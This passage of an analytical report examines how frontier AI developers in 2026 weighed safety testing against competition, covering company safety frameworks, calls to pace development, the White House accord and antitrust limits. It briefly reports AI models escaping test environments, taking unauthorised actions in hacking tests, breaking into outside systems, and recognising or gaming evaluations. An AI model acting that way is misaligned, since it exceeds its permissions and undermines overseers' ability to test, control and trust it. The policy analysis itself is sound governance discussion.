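Rivals were having similar trouble, which may have made it easier for OpenAI to slow down. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also escaped from test environments, and Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. A developer risks less by stopping first if it expects its rivals to stop for repairs too. On September 11, Siddiqui reported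 that at a staff meeting Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers, though agreement might be difficult.

### Government pressure

Government pressure clearly caused one of the delays. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to release GPT-5.6 in stages and to let officials approve access customer by customer. OpenAI's compliance is weak evidence of how much care it would take without such pressure.

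Its role in the later decisions is harder to judge. TechSpot notes that shortly before OpenAI announced its August slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders had warned AI companies that the Senate might act if they did not slow down. But the break-in and the Astra test results came at about the same time and would have been reason enough to slow down. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said officials examined Astra before its release and asked for no changes. The Next Web (2026) describes this as weak reassurance. Under a June executive order, developers may give agencies access for up to 30 days before a broad release, but the arrangement is voluntary.

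OpenAI confirmed the end of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House. On the same day, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The timing helped OpenAI look responsible, which could explain why Jain gave The Wall Street Journal an interview about the decision. But it does not explain the decision itself well, since OpenAI could have kept quiet about a model it had not yet launched.

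### How much the cases prove

Evidence that companies rushed safety testing comes mostly from leaks, while evidence of restraint comes mostly from the companies themselves. Anonymous employees take a risk by speaking, and their accounts are stronger evidence when several agree. But they may be unusually unhappy or see only part of the process. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through. Someone in that position could honestly report that a test was skipped when another team had run it, or fail to notice that nobody had run a test. Companies have much more reason to publicise a cancelled launch than a shortened test.

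Time is also a poor measure of how good the tests are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise a test or exploit loopholes in it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A dangerous ability could therefore go undetected however long the testing lasts. If a model behaves well only during tests, testing it for longer may increase confidence in the model without revealing anything new about it.

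Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess, so governments must either act early with measures that may not work or wait and risk acting too late. They also found that, although 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most risk management was still voluntary. Outsiders therefore depend on what each company chooses to reveal, which is why so much of the record consists of leaks and announcements.

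News coverage distorts the record further. Suppose a developer makes 20 releases, 10 of them within a month after a rival's launch, and shortens testing for five of those 10 and five of the other 10. Competition has made no difference, but a reporter who looks into the releases that followed a rival's launch will find five apparent examples of competition shortening testing. Because frontier models now appear every few weeks, almost any hurried release will closely follow a rival's launch.

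None of the cases shows what the developer would have done without the rival. OpenAI might have given GPT-4o one week of tests even if Google had cancelled its conference, and it might have dropped GPT-6.1 Astra sooner if Anthropic had been a year behind. Developers could provide much better evidence by recording each model's planned release date, its planned tests and any later changes to either. An auditor could then check whether developers shortened their plans more often in the weeks after a rival took the lead than at other times.

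## Company policies and agreements on slowing down when rivals do not

Some developers have put in writing what they will do when a rival is ahead of them or less careful. Because they made these commitments before facing that pressure, outsiders can later compare their conduct with their promises.

### OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on AGI could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

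A leader that believed such a promise could slow down more easily. In a race between two developers, a leader that expects its follower to stop competing and help can use its whole lead for testing. If a third developer has made no promise, the leader can slow down only as much as its lead over that developer allows.

OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI for its promise to apply. It could also conclude that the promise no longer applies because OpenAI reached AGI first. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI's leaders openly invoked the arrival of AGI when they released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

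It is also unclear whether the promise in OpenAI's charter still stands. OpenAI repeated it in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models. But Altman (2026) left it out of the five principles he set out in April in *Our principles*. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Unlike the charter promise, which would end the competition, this kind of collaboration would allow companies to go back to competing afterwards.

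Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But Altman did not withdraw the promise to do so, and OpenAI kept the charter on its website. He also wrote that the company would be open about when, how and why its operating principles change. A plain statement about whether this promise still holds would be consistent with that commitment.

### When a rival takes less care

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 addresses the case of a careless rival and sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a "High" model, such as one that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A "Critical" model, which could cause severe harm in unprecedented ways, needs safeguards even during development.

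If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area. It must first:

- rigorously confirm that this has happened
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledge the change
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim

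OpenAI summarized the same conditions in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* when it announced the policy. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

The argument for the clause rests on marginal risk, which is the risk that one more model adds. If attackers can already use a rival's unguarded model and OpenAI's is no more capable, weakening OpenAI's safeguards gives them little that they don't already have. The argument fails if OpenAI's model is more capable. It also fails if the rival later fixes or withdraws its model, because OpenAI's would then be easier to abuse.

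The argument is much weaker for the danger that developers lose control of a model, because one company's carelessness does not reduce the risk from another company's model. If two poorly controlled models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 2%.

A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' dangerous models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. OpenAI attaches none of the four conditions to this step, although it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. OpenAI's executives can also decide without the group, though the board can reverse their decisions.

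Google DeepMind gives itself more discretion than OpenAI. In the 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presents some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society much less good if only one company takes them. It says its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it does not commit in the framework to confirming a rival's conduct or announcing a change.

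Anthropic's policy changed the most. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause training if it could not yet provide the safeguards a more dangerous model needed. It dropped that promise in February 2026. *Time* magazine reported that the new version commits Anthropic to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors sped ahead.

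Anthropic's condition follows the logic of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a developer with a wide lead can be more careful about safety. But a company near the front can often deny that it is the leader. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on the Epoch Capabilities Index was well within the uncertainty of the scores. If OpenAI had made the same promise, each company could honestly have believed that the duty to delay fell on the other.

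### Whether OpenAI's framework still applies

In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach when it published a second document on its legal obligations. On August 18, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to combine safeguards for training and release. But on September 1, when it rated Astra as its first Critical model, it still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

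That version contains the strictest rule in any of OpenAI's policies. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet defined that standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It described stronger safeguards for Astra in the September 1 announcement and began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI sets the standard itself, so the length of any halt depends largely on its own judgment. Still, it responded to Astra by adding safeguards, not by reducing them as the rival clause permits.

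### If a rival releases first and untested

Suppose a competitor releases a model with Astra's abilities and has not tested it at all. The four commitments then leave each company free to do the following:

| Commitment | What the company may do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Keep competing, since the rival is not "safety-conscious" |
| OpenAI's framework | Require weaker safeguards, if it meets all four conditions |
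| Google DeepMind's framework | Drop protocols that other developers have not adopted |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Keep developing, unless it leads and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |

The charter promise applies only to a careful rival, the kind that gives others the least reason to panic. What Anthropic's promise to match its competitors requires depends on which competitors it means, because matching a company that did no testing would not require Anthropic to do any either.

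OpenAI's clause would rarely help it release a model sooner. The clause covers safeguards, so the company must still run its automated evaluations on every frontier model before release. It must also examine the rival's model to confirm its capabilities, which takes time.

But OpenAI does not need the clause to save time, because the framework sets no minimum testing period. In 2025, OpenAI could attribute its shorter tests to more efficient methods. A developer can therefore shorten its tests in response to a rival without invoking a written exception. Such a response is the central fear about sudden leads.

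### Calls to slow down together

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not commit anyone to a delay. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability.

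For a few weeks that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. Siegler points out that the comparison is imperfect because no formal agreement stopped AI developers from overtaking each other.

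In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the call. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reports.

They did not all want the same thing. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and common rules for reporting incidents. Neither measure would slow a developer down by itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described pacing as collective action by developers combined with government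 measures to change their incentives, and promised concrete proposals "soon".

Amodei was more specific on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a law on frontier developers:

- Developers would have to assess their models' risks.
- They would accept outside tests and have evaluators working inside the company.
- The government could block risky training.
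- A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it used a much stronger model to help build the next one.

He opposes a general pause. The waiting period is aimed at the feedback loop in which a better model speeds up its own developer's research. It would set a developer back less than a complete stop, because people and older models could continue the work. At the 2026 pace of about 23 index points a year, a complete stop of 60 to 90 days would set a developer back roughly four to six points. That is more than the two-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in September, so a developer would hesitate to wait alone.

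Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with safeguards required before each increase. The limits would be "evolving", and Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

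Downes notes that OpenAI mentions "perplexity" as a measure of progress. The term usually describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. If OpenAI means it in this sense, a limit based on it could miss large jumps in capability, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at reasoning without making it better at predicting text. DeepSeek's R1 gained most of its advantage over V3 through reinforcement learning.

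### The White House accord

Several heads of frontier developers have signed a joint safety agreement that does not limit how fast they develop AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to four layers of protection, which Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* lists as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

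The signatories also said they would work to ensure that their AI does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people might watch over it. The signatories left open whether these steps should become law.

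Auditors would check whether a company's controls work, and a committee of its board would consider their reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that some signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. An independent audit could still help where a company's own checks fail. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

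Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Trump had promised earlier in the day that he would "never stifle" the technology. Alex Pascal, of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race. Gan's model supports the need to change the race, since audits in the model do not slow developers that can still choose their speed.

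The proposals and the accord therefore differ most in whom they would bind and how far they would limit speed:

| | Whom it would bind | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nobody | None, but asks for the tools to set one |
| Amodei, November | Frontier developers, by law | A wait between generations, and a government power to block training |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Developers that agree to it | Safeguards before each step up in capability |
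| White House accord, September | The companies that signed, "morally" | None |

### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Siegler reports that cynics think the leading developers want to stop others from following them, or are short of money or computing power. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found a variety of proposals without clear rules, as well as pushback from competitors such as the Canadian developer Cohere.

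Part of the objection is that the cost of complying would fall hardest on small companies. If audits and documents cost $20 million a year, a developer with $17 billion in quarterly revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue would spend a fifth of it. A law can largely avoid burdening start-ups by covering only companies with very capable models or very high revenue.

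Exempting small companies does not help a follower already close to the frontier. If a law halved every developer's speed, the follower would need twice as long to close the same gap. A limit on capability would be better for the follower, which could advance at full speed until it reached the limit, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against rules that slow everyone equally than against rules that make the leader wait.

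Axios reports that Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. This lobbying weakens the case that OpenAI wants such rules to shut out competitors, because it would then have less reason to fight them. It also casts doubt on how much restraint OpenAI would accept if restraint became compulsory.

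### Antitrust law and the need for legislation

Developers that agreed to delay their next models could break American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Arguing that the delay improves safety is not a reliable defence. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

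Developers can probably share test methods and safety standards with less antitrust risk, since that does not restrict what they sell. A joint delay would be much safer legally if the government were involved. Congress could require the delay or exempt an agreement from antitrust rules. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence, and companies that follow one can use it as a defence in an antitrust suit. It is uncertain whether officials could stretch the act to cover an AI slowdown.

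A law would also bind companies that would never sign a pact. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, but the White House may well oppose it.

### Developers outside the agreement

No American law or agreement binds developers in China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." Trump described the competition as a race with no second place. The American and Chinese governments had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he saw little reason to cooperate further while the United States was ahead.

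Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to train on and less advanced methods and models to steal. DeepSeek's R1 gives this some support, since DeepSeek built it after OpenAI announced what kind of training worked. A US slowdown would have less effect on discoveries that Chinese developers make themselves.

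The size of the American lead also limits how long developers could wait. If the lead is about seven months, a complete stop of 90 days would use up a little over 40% of it, and three such stops would use up all of it if China continued at full speed. Amodei's waiting period would use up less, because some research would continue and Chinese progress might also slow. American developers could therefore delay somewhat without an agreement with China, but they would probably need one for a long series of delays.

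Such an agreement would be hard to verify. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can depend on each firm learning quickly that the other has started racing. Evaluators who work inside American companies could help detect racing among those companies, but they have no comparable access to Moonshot or DeepSeek.
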